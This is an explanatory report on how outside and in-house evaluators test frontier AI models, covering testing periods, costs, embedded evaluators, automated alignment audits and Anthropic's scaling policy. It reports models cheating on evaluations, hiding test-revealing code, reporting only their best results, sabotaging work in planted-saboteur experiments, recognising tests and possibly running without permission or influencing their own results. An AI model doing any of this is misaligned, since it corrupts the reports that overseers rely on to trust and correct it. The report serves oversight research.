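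OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", a new set of questions meant to show whether METR's results could be misleading. For example, if a developer penalises a model for suspicious reasoning during training, the model may learn to hide its intentions, and its reasoning will then falsely reassure anyone who reads it. A checklist takes far less time than an experiment, but METR had to rely on OpenAI's answers.

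METR concluded that GPT-5 and small improvements on it were unlikely to create either danger. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that better access and better methods had allowed "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models", as quoted in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. The conclusion doesn't cover other dangers, such as whether GPT-5 could help someone make a biological weapon. METR also warned that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

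SecureBio waited longer than those six days for updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, but METR's findings about GPT-5 were reassuring, so OpenAI didn't need extra time to fix the model.

METR reused its GPT-5 result three months later. It received a checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, on 4 November 2025 and shared preliminary findings ten days later. METR judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5, partly because OpenAI had not changed the architecture or training incentives in ways that mattered for the dangers METR was testing for. The evaluation took two weeks instead of three, but this depended on information from OpenAI, because METR could hardly have learned about the training from tests alone.

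### How long other testers had

Most of the periods below come from the list compiled by miclchen, and the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from SecureBio's own report.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Documented period |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Mostly a single week |
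| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
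| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days |

These figures show no overall trend. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from about a week to three weeks, then fell to two. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days to three working days in less than three months. SecureBio's time with OpenAI's models more than doubled between April and November 2026.

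The periods also measure different things. OpenAI's and METR's figures for o3's testing period differ by almost a week, perhaps because one counted days of work and the other counted the whole project. A tester who receives a model seven days before launch may have fewer than seven days to test it. Many developers and evaluators publish no figure, and their testing periods could be shorter or longer than those in the table.

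In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The UK institute's three days with Opus 4.6 fit that description, but SecureBio got 18 days a few months later. Testing time probably depends more on the developer and the launch date than on any general trend. Almost every documented period is shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations.

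Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, had so little time with Opus 4.6 that it declined to give a formal assessment. It received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest. It would have needed to develop new experiments, which it expected to take significant time.

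Anthropic released Opus 4.6 based on other evidence, including tests by the UK institute and another outside group, Andon Labs. The company called its safety evaluation of the model the most comprehensive it had yet attempted. So Anthropic was doing more of its own testing while at least one outside evaluator had too little time to reach a conclusion.

Apollo withheld its assessment, which gave readers more accurate information than running its old tests and reporting a pass would have. But this did not delay the launch. An evaluator that runs out of time can only decline to vouch for the model, and the developer can still release it.

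Extra time can also reverse a finding. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The team found two security flaws and at first thought that attackers couldn't exploit them. After further analysis, it combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The launch date didn't cut this work short because the team went on to test the released product.

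### Why each evaluation takes more work

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR estimates the horizon by testing the model on tasks of many lengths. It put Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR attributed the estimate's upper limit of more than 20 hours to a shortage of test data.

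In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. The number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made the estimates for recent models more precise. However, only five tasks take 16 hours or more. METR needs more tasks of that length as models improve, because shorter tasks can't measure a model that completes nearly all of them.

Long tasks are expensive to add because someone has to write each one, make sure it works, and find out how long it takes a person. Timing one expert on each of 17 eight-hour tasks would take 136 hours and cost $13,600 at $100 an hour, the rate many of GPT-4's red-teamers received. METR has already simulated working with models that can do 200-hour tasks, according to its *Progress Report March* (2026). One timed attempt at such a task would take an expert five weeks and cost $20,000 at the same rate, and the expert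 might fail. METR can estimate a task's length instead, which is cheaper but adds uncertainty.

These expenses are part of *F* in the formula for yearly testing costs, and METR has to pay them again once the longest tasks become too easy for the best models. How soon that happens depends on how quickly models become more capable, rather than on how many are released.

Cheating makes the results harder to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR got three very different results, depending on how it counted such attempts:

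| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

All three methods have drawbacks. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success treats finding a flaw in the test as the skill being tested. Leaving out these attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative ones for a strong model.

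METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, relying on long-term trends and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. An evaluation meant as an independent check therefore depended partly on the developer's own results.

The work of finding cheating has to be repeated for every new model, because a person or another AI model has to read its rollouts. METR suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so a careful tester might want to try several wordings and read those rollouts too.

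The effect is much smaller when a test has many short tasks. A month after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic found three more instances of cheating in a web-search test. Correcting for them lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%, whereas the highest estimate for Sol was more than 20 times the lowest.

Models are also getting better at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records, some of tests and some of real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

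These scores show that models can recognise tests when asked, but not how often they do so unprompted or whether they then behave differently. Testers still have to make their scenarios more realistic or measure whether the model knows it is being tested as well as how it behaves.

Some of that work has to be repeated for each model. Li and colleagues found that questions revealing one model's awareness may not work on another, so they chose a new set of up to five questions for each. Their results were most reliable when they used real conversations from the same family of models. Testers may not have such conversations before a release, and the statistical correction that Li and colleagues offer as a substitute only partly makes up for their absence.

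Agents are more complicated to test because their results also depend on the scaffold and any other agents they work with. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford University who studies AI evaluations, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each addition adds more sources of variation to the result. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its agent software for Sol, which saved METR some of the work of finding a suitable configuration.

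### Who pays, and who grants access

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations. Donors fund it, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it access to their models and tokens to run them, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR therefore depends on the companies' goodwill for access but not for income.

METR hired more researchers and operations staff in the first half of 2026, but it lists only two model evaluation reports for that year, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with nine for 2025. The list is incomplete, since METR also tested the model behind Mythos 5.2. The drop is partly deliberate. In November 2025, METR (2025) announced that it would periodically assess whole companies, because the danger of losing control of AI depends both on how a company uses its models and on what each model can do.

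Evaluators also have running costs that don't depend on how many models they test. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits which employees can see what, so that it can be trusted with unreleased models and trade secrets. A small organisation has to pay for these precautions even if it tests only two models a year.

Companies pay some other evaluators directly. OpenAI gives assessors funding or subsidised computing and says the payment doesn't depend on their findings, according to Stan Ventures, a marketing firm that summarised the company's terms. Anthropic is funding Faculty's work. Faculty is an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, which already had a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that an evaluator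 with this kind of access to a company should have no other significant business with it.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, compares the arrangement to the market for bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond sellers paid for their own ratings and could shop around for a favourable one. She wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators instead, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

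Pooled funding would remove one reason for evaluators to please a company, but they would still need its permission to test unreleased models. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side." He believes this dependence leads to short testing periods, limited connections and expensive benchmarks. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's state assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had admitted being careful in the hope that companies would let them back in. Even government testers rely on voluntary agreements with OpenAI.

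METR's contract for the Sol evaluation required OpenAI's legal and communications staff to approve the report before publication. METR understood that they were checking only for confidential information, and it says it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on information it had not made public. METR therefore warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

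People in the field disagree about whether more money would help. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, points out that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. If expertise is the main limit, funding and training more evaluators should increase the number of models tested, but if Chan is right, the new evaluators will face the same deadlines. Apollo's experience with Opus 4.6 supports Chan, because Apollo had the expertise and lacked only time. METR's small number of reports is weaker evidence for the Forum's view, since METR chose to concentrate on other work.

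In September 2026, California's governor signed one law that sets standards for organisations that check AI systems and another that creates a register of evaluators. Developers still don't have to give those organisations any particular amount of time for testing.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Pre-release tests, however long, cannot answer some questions. Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, which METR found reassuring because OpenAI had noticed the problem and reported it. If a later model shows fewer faults, OpenAI may have trained it better, or the model may have learned to hide them. METR believes outsiders can't tell which without deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

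Embedded evaluators work inside a company, where they can follow training and talk to staff, but another organisation employs them. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give such evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise.

Anthropic's first team was in place by 15 October. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can object publicly. SecureBio, which is reviewing part of a risk report, has more limited access and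 needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

METR's terms are better than those offered to evaluators shortly before. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo will send six people for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

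In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that OpenAI's arrangement does not meet Altman's promise. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. None of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

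Three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October also consider the terms inadequate. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the company dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The published terms support the researchers' main complaint, though all three have reason to resent the company.

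Neither company has said what these arrangements cost. Apollo's project amounts to 24 months of one person's work. At an assumed $25,000 a month for salary and overheads, that would cost $600,000, not counting the computing power OpenAI provides or the time its employees spend answering questions. The companies have also discussed having their own staff watch embedded evaluators at work, which would raise the cost.

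With an embedded team, much of the cost of outside testing stays fixed however many models a company releases. At the same assumed rate, METR's six people at Anthropic would cost $1.8 million a year, or about $138,000 per launch with 13 launches a year and about $69,000 with 26.

But the lower figure reflects less scrutiny of each model. Even if the team did nothing else, it would have 24 person-weeks per model with 13 launches and 12 with 26. An embedded team can avoid some repeated work because it already has its equipment and knows the company's systems. It can also start before a model is finished, so it has less need for a long testing period just before launch. But it still has to read new results for every model.

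Some of METR's work will apply to several models. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several new weaknesses. Fixing a monitor can make every model it covers safer, so OpenAI doesn't need to repeat the whole exercise for each release.

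METR's assessments of whole companies spread the cost in a similar way. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single month. It concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start running without permission, but could not hide a large operation from an active investigation. Such an assessment doesn't cost more when companies launch more models, but it can become outdated when a company releases a much more capable one, and METR expected the danger to grow within months.

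Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that Anthropic's team is large enough. He said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams of inspectors, backed by decades of established procedure.

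Larger teams would be hard to find. To protect trade secrets, the companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Six AI companies have signed a voluntary White House accord that includes outside assessment. If each took a separate team of six, they would need 36 full-time evaluators, almost twice the 20 people METR employed in March 2024.

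## Alignment audits: from human teams to automated auditors

In March 2025, Anthropic gave teams of researchers a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a goal and keep it secret, and asked the teams to work out what the goal was. This exercise, called an auditing game, was meant to test the auditors. In a real alignment audit, nobody knows in advance what there is to find, so a report of no problems may only mean that the auditors missed something.

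Auditing games with people are hard to repeat. Auditors who have learned the answer can't play the same game again, and some are more skilled than others. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) calls it "near-impossible" to recruit enough experts for statistically meaningful results. If a new tool raised the share of teams that find a hidden goal from half to three-quarters, detecting the improvement would take about 60 teams with the tool and 60 without it, according to the sample-size formula from the laboratory trial.

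Real audits need the same scarce people. After auditing Claude Opus 4 in the spring of 2025, Anthropic warned that unassisted researchers might not keep up, because there would be more models to audit and more to check in each one. More models increase *N* in the formula for yearly testing costs, and more checks make each audit more expensive. Anthropic responded by giving much of the work to other models.

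### How an automated audit works

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool that runs an audit with three models: the target, an auditor that talks to it, and a judge that scores the conversation. An audit has four steps:

1. A researcher writes seed instructions, each a short description of a situation to try. In one, the auditor plays a partner at a wealth management firm. The firm's files reveal that its AI adviser will soon have to favour risky investments, which bring in higher fees.
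2. The auditor model turns the seed into a full scenario. It writes the target's standing instructions, plays the user, and makes up the results of any tools the target tries to use. If a line of questioning fails, it can go back and try another.
3. The judge model picks out important passages from the transcript, then scores it on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user.
4. The researcher sorts the transcripts by score, reads the most worrying ones and improves the seeds.

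Anthropic's researchers spent more than an afternoon building a test of how much models rely on their written reasoning. A few months later, they rebuilt it with Petri in about 15 minutes.

People still have to supply ideas for test scenarios, because current models are poor at inventing realistic ones. The auditor also needs supervision. Early versions either pressured the target until it misbehaved or gave up at the first refusal. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro served as the auditor, it mistook itself for the target about 10% of the time. A developer that switches to a newer auditor model may therefore have to adjust the auditor's instructions again.

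Petri's scores are useful mainly for comparing models. They depend on the mix of seeds, many of which aren't designed to provoke the behaviour in question, so a score of 2 for deception means little by itself. If a developer adds new seeds, it has to run them on an older model as well as the new one to see which behaves better. Anthropic says it has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so it pays for these runs with each release.

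### How much human labour remains

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) measured how well a person and an automated auditor work together. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions for comparison. An automated auditor tested all five with the settings of a real audit, which produces about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

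Bowman classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two. The automated auditor by itself exposed only one saboteur. It had flagged sabotage in individual transcripts from the other two saboteurs, but its summary left this evidence out and its average scores obscured it. For example, if 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 and the others score 2, the average rises only from 2 to 2.08. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

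Two hours for five models is 24 minutes each. A person doing the whole audit by hand might need half an hour to hold each conversation and five minutes to read it. At that rate, 2,100 conversations would take 1,225 hours, or about 31 working weeks, including 175 hours of reading. At five minutes per transcript, Bowman could have read only about 24 in two hours, so he depended heavily on the judge model to put the ones most worth reading at the top.

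A real audit takes more than 24 minutes of human time. The game was a lightweight version, and nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they did. The alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 fills 68 pages of its system card. Besides the automated audit, it covers a review of the training data, reports from staff who used the model, tests of the model's ability to commit sabotage, and an examination of its internals. People have to plan each of these and interpret the results.

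### How often automated auditors succeed

In July 2025, Anthropic reported results for three auditing agents. The first, an investigator, played the game that Anthropic had given to human teams in March. It found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If attempts were independent, ten of them at 13% each would have a 75% chance of at least one success. But investigators can make the same wrong guess, and the combining agent still has to pick out the right answer.

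Another agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names, such as sycophancy. In 88% of runs, its tests correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it. Anthropic also built a red-teaming agent, which holds hundreds of conversations at once without being told what to look for. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

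Anthropic had used the March game both to develop and to test the investigator, so 42% may be too optimistic for an unfamiliar model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provided a broader test. It used 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations or being secretly loyal to a country, and not to confess to it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each one and then made ten guesses at its planted behaviour. The investigation counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

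Using only ordinary conversation, Haiku succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. Its best tool, which had a helper model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. The other 42.0% failed despite ten guesses.

With summaries of Petri transcripts, Haiku's overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%, and the kinds of behaviour it found changed. It identified models that defer too much to users in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 through ordinary conversation, but its successes on models with a planted behaviour about animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. Petri's default seeds mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, and Sheshadri and colleagues ran them unchanged. The range of an automated audit is therefore limited by its seeds, and extending them takes human work.

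Evaluating auditing tools is expensive. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 sets of tools and ran Haiku 16 times on each model with each set, for a total of 11,648 investigations. They could not afford this for every design decision, so they developed the tools using cheaper checks on 12 of the models. A developer doesn't have to repeat this work for each release, but it does need to check periodically that its tools still work on newer models.

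In March 2026, Anthropic introduced "abstractive red-teaming", an automated search for categories of ordinary user questions that reliably make a model act out of character. A developer could write new questions in a category to test its next model, which is harder to do from a list of old jailbreaks.

### Why interpretability costs recur

Anthropic said that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were essential to the investigator's success in the March game. In AuditBench, tools that examine a model's internals did worse than the best conversational ones. The way researchers planted the behaviours may explain why the results differ. Examining the internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models that had learned from documents describing their behaviour, but made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Sheshadri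 and colleagues took the idea of using such documents from the March game.

These tools have to work with a particular model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent what the model is processing at each layer. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something people can recognise, such as flattery or an error in code.

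Researchers train an autoencoder on the activations of one model, usually at one layer. A new model trained from scratch may represent a concept such as flattery with completely different numbers, even if it behaves much like its predecessor. Researchers can reuse their methods and software for the new model, but they have to collect new activations, train another autoencoder and label its features.

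Other tools need less work:

| Tool | Work needed for a newly trained model | Result in AuditBench |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Train a new network and label its features | Little benefit |
| Activation oracle, a language model that describes activations in words | Train a new oracle | Better than ordinary conversation on 8 of 14 behaviours |
| Steering vector, a set of numbers added to the activations to change behaviour | Recalculate it from pairs of prompts | One kind helped on 8 of 14 behaviours; another cut overall success to 22.3% |
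| Logit lens, which reads the model's unfinished predictions at a middle layer | Almost none | Little benefit |

Developers can avoid some of the expense by reusing autoencoders when they update an existing model. The main AuditBench models were all modified versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, so Sheshadri and colleagues could apply autoencoders from the company Goodfire to all of them. A company could do the same for a small update like those to GPT-4o. But an autoencoder trained before the update may lack a feature for whatever the update added, which is what auditors most want to see. This may be one reason autoencoders helped so little in AuditBench.

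Auditors can also save work by comparing the internals of two models and concentrating on the differences, instead of interpreting everything again. Anthropic used this method, called model diffing, in its assessment of Opus 4.6. Like other forms of evidence reuse, it won't reveal a fault that both models share.

AuditBench gives developers little reason to train new autoencoders for every release, but it doesn't show that autoencoders are useless. Sheshadri and colleagues found that Haiku often used a tool too little, failed to separate useful evidence from noise, or drew no conclusion from the evidence it had. A human expert or a stronger model might do better with the same features.

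### The price of an automated audit

*Inspect Petri*, from the evaluation company Meridian Labs, documents the current version of the tool, which the company develops with the UK AI Security Institute. The full default audit uses more than 170 seeds, with up to 30 turns each, and typically takes "a few hours and a non-trivial API spend" (fees for using the models).

A rough estimate is possible. Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens, and both the auditor and the target reread the conversation every time. Over 30 turns, each of them reads 465,000 tokens. The judge reads the finished transcript of 30,000 tokens once. That makes 960,000 tokens per seed. At $16 per million, the average price on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, 170 seeds would cost about $2,600. Adding more models changes the bill as follows:

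| Models used | Tokens per seed | Cost of 170 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor, one judge | 960,000 | $2,600 |
| One auditor, five judges | 1,080,000 | $2,900 |
| Five auditors, five judges | 5,400,000 | $14,700 |

Extra judges add little cost because they only read existing conversations, while each extra auditor has to conduct a new one. The true cost could be several times lower than estimated, since many conversations end early and providers charge less for text a model has already processed. Using the most expensive models could raise the cost.

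On the same assumptions, the 2,100 transcripts of an Anthropic audit would cost about $32,000, or $420,000 a year with 13 launches. Anthropic runs its own models, so it wouldn't pay public prices, but even at those prices a year of automated audits would cost less than a quarter of the 2025 laboratory trial. Automation also shortens the schedule, because the computing takes only a few hours and fits into even a very short testing period. The time people need for reading and follow-up is harder to shorten.

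### Automating repairs as well

After finding a fault, a developer has to fix it and test the model again. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that Claude could do much of this work. They gave it ten kinds of failure to fix, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. For each, Claude repeatedly searched the literature, proposed a training method, applied it to a small model and measured the result.

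Chen and colleagues measured how far each method closed the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score. The results ranged from 26% to 96% across the ten failures. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while six experienced safety researchers working under the same rules closed 20%.

The conditions of the comparison favoured Claude. The study's 28 human participants had up to eight hours each and could not revise their methods after seeing the results, while Claude submitted more than 150 attempts in a single run on deception. Anthropic therefore treats the result mainly as support for having Claude find promising methods that people then refine.

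Another experiment comes closer to what a developer does before a release. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. If repairs this fast work on real faults, a developer could fix and retest a model within a short testing period.

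Faster repairs require more testing because each attempt must be scored, and 50 full Petri audits would cost about $130,000 by the estimate above. A model can also improve on a particular test without improving in general. In the main experiments, Claude tried to raise scores on public benchmarks, while Chen and colleagues reserved other benchmarks and Petri to check the best methods. Those methods passed, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But a developer that keeps using its reserve tests to choose between repairs will eventually need new tests.

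The agents' own time is cheap. In an earlier experiment on automated research, Anthropic paid about $18,000 for 800 hours of work by Claude agents, or $22 an hour. That included the cost of training small models; training runs on a leading model would cost more. Many of GPT-4's red-teamers earned more than four times that hourly rate.

People also have to check what the agents did. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three projects at Arcadia Impact, reports that each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon. Researchers who looked through them often formed a false impression. At ten minutes each, 200 changes would take about 33 hours to read.

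Chen and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 check about 1,600 transcripts of their research agents for cheating, and it found attempts in 39 of them (2.4%). These included copying the answers to a test and reporting only the best results. The true number could be higher, since the model doing the checking may have missed some.

### When the judge resembles the model under test

A judge model may have the same faults as the model being tested, especially if one company trained both. It may score related models too generously, or overlook a harmful answer because it would have given the same one.

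When Anthropic first published Petri, it checked whether judges favoured models from their own developer. It tested 14 models with 111 seeds, using five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as both auditors and judges, so each tested model took part in 555 conversations and received 2,775 scores. GPT-5 rated itself and two other OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did, but agreed with them more closely on other companies' models. Anthropic calls the evidence for such bias slight.

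The two Claude judges agreed with each other more than any other pair, so a second judge from the same family adds less independent evidence than one from another company. By the cost estimate above, using a mixed panel of five judges adds only about 13% to the bill, so a developer has little financial reason to rely on a single judge. A developer may be reluctant to send transcripts from an unreleased product to a competitor's model, but it could run an openly available model on its own computers instead.

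Shared blind spots are harder to measure. When Treutlein and colleagues trained their saboteurs, they used the original, unsabotaged model to grade the results. It recognised blatant sabotage and never reported any in the two harmless models, which shows that a model can competently judge close variants of itself. But the researchers had planted the fault only in the saboteurs. The judge might have missed a fault that both models had acquired in their original training. Panels that mix models from different companies don't fully solve this problem, because the companies train on much of the same text.

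In the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic reports that its staff used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure used to evaluate it, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". The company acknowledges that a misaligned model could use such access to influence its own results, and that staff may accept code changes they don't fully understand as schedules stay tight.

Anthropic replies that the risk was not significant in this case. It believes its current training methods are unlikely to give a model dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. It says it is monitoring the risk and developing countermeasures.

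The lack of evidence is only partly reassuring, because it may rest in part on tests that Opus 4.6 helped to repair. Anthropic's confidence in its training doesn't depend on those tests, but an audit is meant partly to check whether the training worked. Outside tests offer some independent support, but they were limited here because the UK institute had only three working days and Apollo Research gave no formal assessment. An older model could have done the debugging, or a person could have reviewed every change, but either would probably have taken longer.

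In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agrees with Anthropic's decision to release the model but writes that "the process Anthropic uses is breaking down" and may not give the right answer for later models. In one of his examples, Anthropic had a model search a sample of 1,000 test transcripts for signs that Opus 4.6 was deliberately underperforming. Anthropic thought a model was unlikely to do this without ever mentioning it in its reasoning, but thezvi doubts that this will remain true of more capable models.

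A different criticism applies even if Opus 4.6 had no bad intentions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, argues that AI research agents could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments without trying to deceive anyone. Much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check, so honest mistakes can survive review. A bug that makes a test too easy has the same effect whether the model introduced it on purpose or by accident. Anthropic's reply about Opus 4.6 addresses hidden goals but does not rule out such mistakes.

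### The November 2026 recommendations

Anthropic again discussed the reliability of its tests in the paper it published on 13 November 2026, four days after releasing Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. "A safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it," the company wrote, as quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Besides the longer simulated conversations described earlier, the paper recommends several changes that would make testing more expensive.

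A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail a person who needs help, so refusals don't prove that a model is safe. Anthropic wants developers to measure both how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. Developers need a set of prompts for each measure, and experts such as psychologists to say what a good answer looks like. Writing the prompts and standards is largely a fixed cost, but each new model has to answer every prompt.

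Anthropic also fails a model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point in a simulated conversation, according to Business Standard. This makes longer tests much stricter. A model with a 1% chance of a bad answer at each turn would fail about 10% of ten-turn conversations. Scores from single-turn and multi-turn tests are not comparable, so a developer that switches from one to the other has to retest an older model to tell whether the new one is better.

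Small design choices, such as the order of the answer options or whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, can also change a result. Anthropic asks developers to report the statistical uncertainty of their results and to document their settings so that others can reproduce them. Documentation takes little work, but trying a test in four formats takes four times as many runs.

The paper also recommends comparing AI judges with human experts, because judges may give higher scores to longer answers or to models from their own company. In August 2026, Anthropic introduced TASTE, a benchmark that measures how well models assess proposals for AI safety research. The assessments of the model Anthropic tested matched those of experienced researchers in 60% of cases. Scoring a transcript is a different and often easier task, so this result is weak evidence about Petri's judges. Comparing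 those judges with human experts would take the experts' time, and a developer would have to repeat the comparison whenever it changed the judge.

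## Anthropic's scaling policy: from testing intervals to periodic risk reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out when the company must assess its models for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The first version, from September 2023, set how often Anthropic had to test. By July 2026 the company had revised the policy eight times, and its main assessment had become a periodic report covering all its models. Over the same period, as its strongest models began to pass its quick tests, Anthropic came to rely more on staff judgement, long written arguments and comparisons with models it had already tested.

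### From three months to six

Under version 1, Anthropic had to test again after a fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. Effective compute counts both larger training runs and better training methods, so a model trained with twice the computing power and methods twice as efficient has four times the effective compute. Anthropic used a time limit to account for later gains from fine-tuning or better prompts because it could not measure them directly.

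In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late. It said the extra days had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize testing often over testing thoroughly and improving their methods.

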